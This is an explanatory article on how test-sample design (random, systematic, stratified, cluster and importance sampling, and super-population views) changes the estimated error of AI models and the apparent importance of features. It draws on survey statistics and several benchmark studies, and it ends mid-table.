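# How the choice of test sample changes an AI model's estimated error and the apparent importance of features

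## What a test sample is used to estimate

A test sample is the set of cases an evaluator uses to estimate how often, or by how much, an AI model is wrong. Each case, or item, might be a question, a prompt, a coding task, an image to label, or a location where the model predicts forest cover. The evaluator scores the model on every item, and the average score is the model's reported accuracy or error.

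Strictly, the average describes only the sample, but readers usually take it to describe something larger, such as how the model does on graduate physics or office work. The target population is all the cases the evaluator wants to make a claim about, and the reported figure estimates what the model would score on all of them. The estimate depends on the sample design, which is the rule the evaluator uses to pick items from the population, including how many to pick. Two careful evaluators can report quite different errors for the same model and population because they picked their items differently.

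### The population and the list

Much of the vocabulary comes from survey statistics. *Coverage and frames*, a set of guidelines from Statistics Canada, distinguishes the target population from the frame, which is the list or map that gives access to the units. Coverage error is the difference between the statistics for the frame and those for the population, and careful sampling from the frame does not reduce it.

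The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 is a common warning about sampling, and *Simple and Systematic Random Sampling* (Thompson, 2021) uses it as a teaching case. The magazine mailed 10 million postcards, got 2.3 million back and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The prediction was wrong partly because the magazine had taken its names from telephone books and car registrations.

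Something similar happens with benchmarks, the published sets of items on which developers compare models. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps in a browser or other software) to a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks' 72,342 tasks cluster heavily in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of management work is digital by the paper's count, and legal work accounts for 0.3%. A language model did the matching, but it agreed with two human annotators around 90% of the time in a check on 90 examples.

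A coding benchmark can still be a good test of coding. The mismatch matters when somebody reads the average over coding tasks as a measure of how well agents do "work". Employment is also only one possible target population. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of real conversations between people and language models, raises the concern that hand-crafted task sets may not match how people use AI. Jobs weighted by number of workers and requests weighted by frequency are different target populations, and the same model can have a different true accuracy on each.

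Evaluators also sometimes leave out items from a fixed test list. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since dropped. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, the group runs models on 484 of the tasks because 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's run are 4.6% of the set, so including them would have changed its score by less than five percentage points, but a change of that size could still change the order of two models with close scores.

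### Measures of error

Where answers are right or wrong, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) write accuracy as the mean of a score Z, where Zᵢ is 1 if the model is right on item i and 0 if it is wrong. The evaluator has N items but can obtain correct labels for only n of them, and uses the mean over those n to estimate the mean over all N.

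Other models predict a quantity, such as a price or the weight of wood on a hectare of land. Write yᵢ for the true value at item i, ŷᵢ for the prediction and ȳ for the mean of the true values in the sample. Three measures are common:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|. This is the average size of a miss.
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]. Squaring gives large misses extra influence.
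- R-squared: R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)². This compares the model with a rule that always guesses the mean. A perfect model gets 1, and a model no better than the mean gets 0.

Suppose a model's estimates of the amount of wood on four forest plots are off by 10, 10, 10 and 50 tonnes. The MAE is 20 tonnes, and the RMSE is about 26 because squaring gives the largest error more weight. R² also depends on how much the true amounts vary. With these errors, it is 0.94 if the plots hold 100, 200, 300 and 400 tonnes, but −0.40 if they hold 220, 240, 260 and 280 tonnes. An evaluator who samples more varied plots can therefore report a much higher R² for a model that is no more accurate on any of them.

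### Bias and standard error

Take a bank of 10,000 exam questions as the target population, with these invented but convenient numbers:

| Group | Questions | Share of the bank | Model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 60% | 95% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

The model would get 5,700 + 1,800 + 100 = 7,600 of the questions in the full bank right, so its true accuracy is 76%. The evaluator does not know this and can grade only 200 answers.

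Suppose she wants to examine all three levels of difficulty and picks 67 easy questions, 67 medium and 66 hard, at random within each group. She should expect about 110 right answers, so a plain average would give an accuracy of roughly 55%. Her grading is correct, but the plain average ignores the fact that each hard question had a 6.6% chance of entering her sample and each easy question only a 1.1% chance.

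Bias is the average of an estimate over repeated samples minus the true value, here about −21 percentage points. Standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate varies from one sample to the next. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not this bias. With 1,000 questions from each group, including every hard question in the bank, her estimate would still be near 55%. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, equals the bias squared plus the standard error squared. Fogliato and colleagues compare only unbiased designs and estimators, so those with smaller standard errors also have smaller mean squared errors.

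She can still use her sample to estimate accuracy on the whole bank. Multiplying each group's accuracy by that group's share of the bank and adding the results gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 76. This is a case of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each sampled item in proportion to one over its chance of being picked.

### Ways of picking the items

The repair works because she knows those chances. According to Statistics Canada's *Sample design*, a probability sample is selected at random, and every unit in the survey population has a known chance, above zero, of being selected. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* describes the main kinds, all of which apply to the question bank.

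In a simple random sample, every set of 200 questions is equally likely to be chosen. A computer draws 200 different numbers from 1 to 10,000, and the evaluator can expect around 120 easy questions, 60 medium and 20 hard, though rarely exactly those counts.

For a systematic sample, she takes every k-th item of an ordered list from a random start. Here k is 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50, so she picks a start between 1 and 50, and only 50 different samples are possible. If the list runs from easy to hard, every sample contains exactly 120, 60 and 20 items from the three difficulty levels. But a systematic sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a repeating pattern that lines up with k. Statistics Canada gives the example of a grocery store with ten sections of ten employees, where each section is listed with its manager first. Taking every tenth name can produce a sample made up entirely of managers.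 Similarly, if the test bank were compiled from fifty-question exams, each with its hardest question last, a start at 50 would select only the hardest question from each exam.

To draw a stratified sample, an evaluator divides the population into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. The allocation is the number of items drawn from each stratum. The equal split above is one allocation, and 120, 60 and 20 would be a proportional one. Evaluators use a disproportionate allocation when a small group matters in its own right. A simple random sample of 25,000 Canadian high-school students would include little more than 100 from Prince Edward Island, too few to learn much about the province. A simple random sample of 200 questions would likewise tend to include too few hard ones. Some benchmarks come with labels that could be used to define strata. OpenAI's *Introducing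 SWE-bench Verified*, for instance, describes annotations that mark 196 of the 500 tasks as fixes that take less than 15 minutes.

Cluster sampling means picking whole groups at random and testing every item in them. An evaluator of coding agents might draw 20 software projects and run the agent on every reported bug in each, which avoids the work of setting up the other projects. But bugs in one project tend to resemble each other, so the estimate is usually less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. Statistics Canada advises taking many small clusters rather than a few large ones.

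Most language-model benchmarks come from none of these procedures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them, treating the items in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% used random selection for at least some of their items, including 7.0% that used no other method. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience samples, which consist of whatever items are readily available. One example in the paper is the AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

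The most common approach in the review was targeted sampling, more often known as purposive sampling. At least part of the sample was chosen this way in 55.2% of the benchmarks. The evaluator defines a space of tasks and uses judgement to pick items from it. For instance, an evaluator might pick news reports with opposing slants to test whether a model can combine them.

A convenience or purposive sample may represent its population well, but the evaluator can't tell from the sampling design whether it does, or how far off the result is likely to be, because no item had a known chance of selection. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected benchmark problems and, if they did not use a probability sample, to discuss how far their conclusions generalize.

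### Fitting, testing and explaining

A sample of items can be used to train a model, test it, or explain its results. A developer fits the model to a training sample, which sets its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. An evaluator tests the finished model on a sample without changing the weights. An analyst may then use a sample to find which features of the items are associated with success or influence the model's output.

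Fitting and testing need separate items, because a model trained on the test questions may score higher on them than on new ones. Prompts and settings also need to be tuned on separate items, since evaluators often adjust them to improve a model's performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from a group of governments, advises a split into three sets with no overlap: a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a small benchmark, they leave few questions for the final score, only 40 to 60 out of 200.

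*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of using a test sample to explain results. NIST statisticians estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, from the answers of 22 language models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, which is a concern for anyone planning to stratify by human labels.

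Analysts explain results in two main ways. The first is to compute feature importance, a score for how much the model's predictions or their accuracy depend on a feature. One method shuffles the feature's values across the items in the sample and measures how far accuracy falls. The second is to regress the item scores on features of the items, such as length or subject, and examine the coefficients, called fitted weights.

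Changing only the test sample can change a finished model's measured error, as it did between 76% and 55%, but not its internal weights. It can also change the importance scores, which are computed on the sample, and the fitted weights of any regression of scores on item features. So a claim that a new test sample "changed the weights" can be true only of the analyst's regression.

### Five views on how to choose

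Researchers disagree about the best way to pick test items, partly because they want to estimate different things.

- Draw items at random with known probabilities, so that, in the case Beaumont (2025), in *Handling non-probability sample data*, makes for official surveys, the validity of the inference does not depend on the assumptions of a model.
- Treat the items as draws from a wider universe of similar questions and model that universe, in order to estimate what NIST calls generalized accuracy (the share the model would get right across the universe) as well as benchmark accuracy (the share it gets right on one fixed set).
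- Hold out whole groups, such as districts or families of tasks that are absent from the training data, to learn how the model does on unfamiliar ground.
- Pick the most informative items, so that a small budget for labels buys as precise an estimate as possible.
- Sample where failure is expected, because an evaluator concerned with safety may care more about the worst cases than about the average.

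## Drawing the sample at random with known probabilities

An evaluator who picks test items at random with known probabilities can defend her estimate without knowing anything about the model being tested. Survey statisticians call this design-based inference, and it is appealing because it requires few assumptions.

In the earlier example, the model would get 76% of the bank's 10,000 exam questions right. The evaluator treats whether it gets each question right as a fixed fact she has not yet looked up. The only randomness comes from the random number generator she uses to choose which questions to grade. She doesn't have to assume that the model's errors are independent or that difficulty follows a particular distribution. By relying on the random draw, she avoids the risk of relying on a statistical model of the population, which, as Fogliato and colleagues point out, gives a more precise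 estimate if the statistical model is right and a less precise one if it is wrong.

The theory developed over about twenty years. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman argued for random selection within strata over purposive selection, and worked out how best to divide a sample among the strata. William and Lillian Madow set out a theory of systematic sampling in 1944. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for samples in which some items are more likely to be selected than others.

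### Why the estimate is unbiased

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is the general form of inverse-probability weighting. Write πᵢ for the chance that item i enters the sample and, as before, Zᵢ for its score. The estimate of accuracy is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Zᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the sampled items.

In the equal split of 67 easy, 67 medium and 66 hard questions, each easy question has a 67 in 6,000 chance of being drawn, so each one drawn counts as about 90 questions. Each medium question drawn counts as about 45, and each hard one as about 15.

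Item i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and adds Zᵢ/πᵢ to the estimate when it does, so over repeated samples it adds πᵢ × Zᵢ/πᵢ = Zᵢ on average. This proof holds for any model, whatever the cause of its errors.

Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, set out two conditions. For an unbiased estimate, every item needs a chance of selection above zero. For an unbiased estimate of the variance (the square of the standard error), every pair of items also needs a chance above zero of appearing in the sample together. The reason for the second condition is visible in the formula for the variance:

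V = (1/N²) Σₖ Σₗ (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ)(Zₖ/πₖ)(Zₗ/πₗ)

Here πₖₗ is the chance that items k and l both enter the sample. The formula sums over pairs, and the evaluator can't estimate the contribution of pairs that can never be sampled together.

When both conditions hold and the sample is reasonably large, she can report her estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Over repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

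### Standard errors for four designs

For a simple random sample, the estimate is the plain average and its standard error is

SE = √[(1 − n/N) × S²/n],

where S² is the variance of the scores across the bank. For right-or-wrong scores, S² is almost exactly the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, here 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824. With 200 questions the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.1824/200), or 3.0 percentage points, so most samples would put the model somewhere between 70% and 82%.

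The factor 1 − n/N accounts for the part of the bank she has already graded. It makes little difference here. If the bank held ten million questions instead of 10,000, the standard error would rise only from 2.99 to 3.02 points.

Part of the error comes from luck in the mix of questions. A simple random sample contains 20 hard questions on average, but that count itself has a standard error of about four, and a sample with 14 hard questions will tend to flatter the model. Stratifying with proportional allocation fixes the counts at 120, 60 and 20. The standard error becomes

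SE = √[(1 − n/N)/n × Σ Wₕ Sₕ²],

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of the bank and Sₕ² is the variance of scores inside it. The sum is 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.1095. The other 0.0729 of the original 0.1824 is variance between the groups, and stratifying removes it. The standard error falls to 2.3 points. A simple random sample would need about 330 questions to do as well.

Neyman's allocation goes further and puts more of the sample where scores vary more. It makes the number drawn from each stratum proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ, the size of the stratum times the standard deviation of its scores. The model's results are least predictable on the medium questions, where Sₕ is 0.49, against 0.22 on the easy ones and 0.30 on the hard ones. The best split of 200 is therefore about 85 easy, 95 medium and 20 hard. The formula is now

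SE = √[(1/n)(Σ Wₕ Sₕ)² − (1/N) Σ Wₕ Sₕ²],

which comes to 2.2 points.

| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 120 | about 60 | about 20 | 3.0 points |
| Stratified, proportional | 120 | 60 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| Stratified, Neyman | 85 | 95 | 20 | 2.2 points |
| Stratified, equal, with weights | 67 | 67 | 66 | 2.4 points |

A plain average of the equally allocated sample gave an answer 21 points too low, but the correct weights remove that bias. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is smaller than a simple random sample's and about a tenth of a point larger than proportional allocation's. Equal allocation also gives the evaluator a more precise estimate of accuracy on the hard questions alone, with a standard error of 3.6 points compared with 6.6 under proportional allocation.

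Neyman's allocation requires the evaluator to know how much scores vary in each stratum before she has graded anything. Suppose she expects the model to get 99.9% of the easy questions right, but it actually gets 95% right. She would then draw only 19 easy questions, 150 medium and 31 hard. Her estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 3.3 points, higher than if she had not stratified at all. Fogliato and colleagues show that, with large strata, proportional allocation never has a higher standard error than a simple random sample, however poorly the strata match the model's errors.

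### Systematic samples and hidden cycles

When the bank is ordered from easy to hard, a systematic sample of every 50th question has the same mix of difficulty as a proportional stratified sample and works much like one. Its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the order within each of the three difficulty groups were haphazard, and probably lower if the list tracked difficulty more finely than the groups do. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide where the groups begin and end.

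A repeating pattern that matches the step, like the managers in the grocery store's list, can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the bank has 200 exams of 50 questions, and every exam has 30 easy questions, then 15 medium ones, then 5 hard ones. A step of 50 lands on the same position in every exam. Of the 50 possible starts, 30 select only easy questions, 15 only medium ones and 5 only hard ones, so the evaluator will report an accuracy of roughly 95%, 60% or 10%. The average over all 50 starts is 76%, so the design is unbiased, but the standard error is about 27 points.

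If she happens to start on an easy position, she also has no warning that her estimate of 95% is too high, because the usual formula for a simple random sample gives a standard error of only 1.5 points. Dagdoug and Haziza name systematic sampling as the notable exception to the condition about pairs. Each question here can share a sample with only 199 of the other 9,999, so a single random start allows no unbiased estimate of the variance.

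Taking several random starts avoids this problem. Four starts with a step of 200 would give four samples of 50 questions, and the spread of their averages gives an unbiased but rough estimate of the variance. In the bank with the cycle, the four averages would usually differ enough for her to notice. A step of 51 would also avoid the cycle, because each pick would fall one position later in its exam than the previous pick. But when the bank is a computer file and the items are already labeled by difficulty, drawing a stratified random sample is about as easy and doesn't depend on the order of the list.

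### What happens when a tool takes the first items

To save money, evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running language-model benchmarks, the option that limits the number of items keeps the first items of each task, in file order. The *CLI Reference* marks this option "For testing only." Inspect, the evaluation program of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shuffles items only if the user switches that option on, so a limited run without it probably follows file order too. An introductory example by UK AISI limits a run to 50 items "for development purposes".

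Using the first 200 questions to try out code is harmless, but their score can be a misleading estimate for the whole benchmark. If the bank of exam questions runs from easy to hard, the first 200 are all easy, and the evaluator would report about 95% for a model whose true accuracy is 76%. Weighting can't correct this figure, because the questions after the 200th had no chance of selection. If a benchmark groups its items by subject, the first 200 may all be about astronomy. Even a file that looks unordered may have an undocumented order.

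A limit can also change the allocation, because it applies to each task separately. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, consists of 57 subtasks in the harness, so a limit of 10 would run 10 items from each. The average of this equal allocation needs weights if the subtasks differ in size.

The evaluator can avoid both problems by drawing the item numbers at random herself and giving the program the list, an option that lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* describes. If she also publishes the list or her random seed, others can check that she did not pick the items by hand.

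### Adding predictions to a random sample

Stratifying uses what the evaluator knows about the items before she draws them. The difference estimator lets her use such knowledge afterwards. She needs a prediction Ẑᵢ of the score for every item in the population, including those she will never grade. Often the model's own confidence in its answer will do. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Ẑᵢ over all items + (1/N) Σ (Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ)/πᵢ over the sampled items.

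The first sum is the accuracy that the predictions imply. The second uses the graded sample to estimate how far off the predictions are on average, and corrects for it.

Suppose the predictor gives every easy question a 90% chance of a right answer, every medium question 70% and every hard question 20%. All three figures are wrong, and together they imply an accuracy of 77% for the bank. In a simple random sample, the graded scores will be one point lower than the predictions on average, so the corrected estimate averages 76%. Its standard error with 200 questions is 2.4 points instead of 3.0, close to what stratifying in advance would have given.

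A bad predictor adds noise but not bias, because the correction removes its average error, however large. If the predictor got the order of difficulty backwards and predicted 10% accuracy on the easy questions, 60% on the medium ones and 95% on the hard ones, the estimate would still centre on 76%, but its standard error would be 4.6 points, which is larger than if the predictions were ignored.

The predictor must not be trained on the graded answers that the evaluator uses to correct it. Dagdoug and Haziza warn that flexible machine-learning predictors trained on the survey sample itself can make both the estimate and its confidence interval unreliable. They recommend cross-fitting, in which the analyst trains the predictor on one part of the sample and applies it to another.

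In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a small set of human labels with a large set of model predictions. Fogliato and colleagues note that, for estimating an average, the method is the same as the difference estimator. A later version adjusts how much the estimate relies on the predictions, which limits the harm from poor predictions.

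Stratifying and correcting use the same information, so doing both adds little. When Fogliato and colleagues stratified finely on the predictions, the difference estimator and the plain weighted average were nearly equally precise. The difference estimator is most useful to someone who has already drawn a simple random sample and can't draw another.

### How much stratifying saves

Stratifying looks like a modest improvement in the exam bank example, but researchers who have tried it on real models report anything from no gain to a very large one.

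The usual measure of a sampling method is its relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error from a simple random sample divided by the mean squared error from the method, with the same number of labels. A relative efficiency of 10 means that 100 labels chosen by the method give about the same error as 1,000 chosen by simple random sampling. For the exam bank with proportional allocation, the relative efficiency is about 1.7.

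In 2024, Fogliato and colleagues ran their tests on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, across a collection of image-classification tasks. They grouped images with similar predicted chances of a right answer into ten strata. The relative efficiency was about 10 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), about 5 on Stanford Cars (pictures of car models), and about 1 on Dmlab Frames, where stratifying gained nothing.

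The gain depends on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. On Dmlab Frames, the predicted chances for images CLIP got right and wrong mostly overlapped, so every stratum contained a similar mixture. Gains also tended to be larger where the classifier was more accurate. Under proportional allocation, a relative efficiency of 10 requires strata that explain 90% of the variance in the scores, which is difficult to achieve using a model's confidence.

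The results for Neyman allocation fit the invented case of the evaluator who expected 99.9%. On Pascal VOC 2007, another image set, the predictions led to too few labels for the images on which CLIP was most confident, even though CLIP's results on those images varied considerably. On some tasks Neyman allocation did worse than simple random sampling. It became dependable once Fogliato and colleagues used predictions from a stronger model and calibrated them, adjusting them on separate labelled data until a predicted 80% was right about 80% of the time. They generally recommend stratifying on predicted accuracy with proportional allocation, but add that the gains may shrink on data unlike the data used to build the predictor.

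#### A test in which stratifying did worst

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of sampling film reviews to test DistilBERT, a small language model that classified each review as positive or negative. They used three data sets, budgets of 50 to 800 labels, and 30 repetitions of each setting. Simple random sampling was among the most accurate methods, and their stratified method had the largest errors, which seems at first to contradict the preceding paragraphs.

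Their failure counts suggest why. With 200 labels from a set of 3,000 reviews, simple random sampling found about 20 misclassified reviews, as expected for a model that is 90% accurate, while the stratified method found 70 to 80. Proportional allocation would also have found about 20, so the stratified method must have drawn heavily from the reviews on which the model was unsure, leaving few labels for the confident majority. This helps find failures but is bad for estimating accuracy, so the experiment is evidence more against lopsided allocation than against stratifying.

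With 800 labels from a set of 1,821 reviews, a method that favours likely failures found 350 failures on average. At the model's stated accuracy of 92.25%, the set contains only about 141. The method can draw the same review more than once, so the count must include repeats, and a developer who wants new bugs to fix would get fewer than 350. The study also covers only one small model on one easy task.

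#### Weighting the draw towards likely errors

Simple random sampling works worst when errors are rare. If a model is wrong on 0.44% of cases, a random sample of 500 cases contains about two errors on average, and about one such sample in nine contains none.

Importance sampling draws items with higher predicted chances of error more often, then weights each item by the ratio of its ordinary chance of being drawn to its adjusted chance. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but an error in an item with a low predicted chance of error gets a very large weight and can distort the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines importance sampling with stratification. The method divides the items into strata, allocates labels in proportion to stratum size, and uses importance sampling within each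 stratum, so that a bad predictor can't deprive a whole stratum of labels.

They tested the combination on six data sets by hiding labels they already had. The table gives relative efficiencies for some of the settings they report. Figures below 1 mean lower efficiency than simple random sampling.

| Data set | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
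| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The gains are largest where errors are rarest. The combination helps most clearly on the breast-cancer data, where importance sampling alone did slightly worse than a random draw. On MNIST, nearly all the gain comes from importance sampling, and the difference between 7.84 and 8.97 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures. On a smaller set of digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination wins under certain conditions, but an evaluator can't verify those conditions without labels. They also tried a range of settings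 for how strongly to favour likely errors and highlighted only some of the results, so an evaluator who has to fix the setting in advance may do less well. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the selection probabilities as labels come in, did better on MNIST, with a relative efficiency of 10.31 at 100 labels, but an adaptive version of stratified sampling reached only 1.02.

#### Checking a language model's judgements

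The measure of error matters too. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, studied language models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. People used to do this grading, and they still have to check a sample of the model's grades against human ones. Merlo and colleagues simulated this check with existing human grades for three document collections and three language models, drawing one grade at a time until the margin of error fell to 0.05.

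They stratified by the language model's grade because the models made more mistakes with some grades than with others. This reduced the number of human labels needed by between 12% and 76% when the measure was mean absolute error. Adding the probability that the model had assigned to its grade raised the largest reduction to about 86%, with Qwen3 30B, one of the three models, needing about 115 human labels on one collection instead of 824. This was the best result among many combinations of model, collection and number of strata, each averaged over only ten runs, so the middle of the range is a better basis for planning.

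Merlo and colleagues then switched to Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. On two collections, stratifying mostly saved labels, up to about 20%. On the third, TREC Robust 2004, it needed more labels than simple random sampling for every model. Qwen3 30B, for example, took 1,512 labels with three strata and 950 with simple random sampling. They blame a lopsided division, which put over 85% of the documents in one stratum, together with an estimator that needs a good number of labels from each stratum. The stratified estimates were also off. For Qwen3 30B they averaged 0.130, while the true kappa was 0.211, a larger gap than the margin of error was supposed to allow. Simple random sampling averaged 0.217. Guarantees that hold for averages do not automatically hold for more complicated measures, so an evaluator who wants to report such a measure should check the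 method on old data first.

### Populations with no list

All of this requires a list to draw from, and evaluators of AI often don't have one. No list exists of the legal questions people will ask chatbots next year, or of all the tasks a company might give an agent. Items missing from a list can't be selected, which violates the first of Dagdoug and Haziza's conditions. If the exam bank had left out the 1,000 hard questions, estimates from properly drawn random samples of the other 9,000 would centre on 83%, and their small standard error would not reflect the seven-point error from the omission.

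The objection has less force for a company that runs the model itself, because its log is a list of past requests. Asgari and colleagues take inputs from the model's actual use as the population, and Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume that the operator collects a new batch of cases at regular intervals. The operator doesn't need the complete list in advance. It could use Poisson sampling, which selects each unit independently with its own known probability. For example, it could give each request a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection as it arrives, though it would not know the final sample size beforehand.

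Outside evaluators rarely have that access, and privacy rules may stop the company from reading what it has sampled. Last month's requests may also not represent next month's, particularly if a new version of the model leads people to ask for help with harder tasks.

Known chances are also easy to lose after the draw. Suppose the evaluator takes a proportional sample of 200 exam questions, finds that her experts can't agree on the answers to the 20 hard ones, and drops them. She can expect 150 right answers out of the remaining 180, which is 83% again. Statistical offices face the same problem when people refuse to answer a survey. The standard remedy, described by Dagdoug and Haziza, is to estimate each person's chance of responding from what the office knows about them, and to weight each response by the inverse of that estimate. This often helps, but the weights now depend on a model of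 who responds, so the sampling design alone no longer justifies the result.

An evaluator without a list can still make a narrower claim about a published benchmark, whose items are all listed. If she runs every item, n equals N, the sampling error is zero, and she knows exactly what the model scores on that benchmark under the settings she used. To claim anything about questions outside the benchmark, she has to make an assumption about how they resemble the ones in it, and no random draw from the benchmark can test that assumption.

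## Treating test questions as a sample from a wider universe

An evaluator who runs a whole benchmark usually wants to learn about a broader ability, such as how well a model does graduate physics. If the question writers had worked a month later, they would have written different questions and the model would have got a different score. On this view, the benchmark is a sample of the questions that could have been written, and the score's error bar should include the uncertainty from which ones were.

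*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper written at Anthropic, set out this approach for language models. It treats the questions as if they came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. With S² again the variance of the scores, the standard error of the average is then SE = √(S²/n). This is the formula for a simple random sample without the factor 1 − n/N, which drops out because the universe is infinite. The justification also changes, because the random draw is now only assumed, whereas in the bank a random number generator picked the questions.

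### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Miller therefore splits the score on question i into xᵢ, the average the model would get if asked that question many times, and a random part that comes from the single answer it happened to give. If the evaluator collects K answers to each question and averages them, the variance of the final score is

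[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K]/n.

Var(x) measures how much the model's average score differs from question to question. E(σ²) measures how much its answers to a single question vary, averaged over the questions. Adding questions reduces both terms, while collecting more answers per question reduces only the second.

If the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can reach that limit without repeats by using the probability the model assigned to the right answer as the score.

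Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model facing a true-or-false question always gives its more probable answer, so every xᵢ in the example becomes 0 or 1 and Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the evaluator gains nothing, and repeating questions no longer reduces the variance. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score moves from 67% to 75%.

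### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question was a separate draw. Reading tests break this assumption because they ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

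A simpler formula from survey statistics helps with planning. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ between the scores of two questions in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. For 500 questions in 100 passages of five, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the test carries as much information as 500/2.2, or about 227, independent questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 1.8.

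An evaluator who can add 500 questions gains much more by using new passages than by adding to existing ones. Another 100 passages with five questions each would raise the effective number of questions to about 455. Five more questions on each of the 100 existing passages would raise it only to 270, and no number of additional questions about those passages could raise it above 333.

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three real tests. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in many languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering made little difference, at 0.51 against 0.46. So an analyst can't guess the size of the correction just from knowing that questions share a passage.

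Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a larger pool of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. A small mathematics model answered the problems in every test.

| Templates × variants | Spread of scores between tests (standard deviation) | How often an ordinary 95% interval held the true score | The same, resampling whole templates |
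|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

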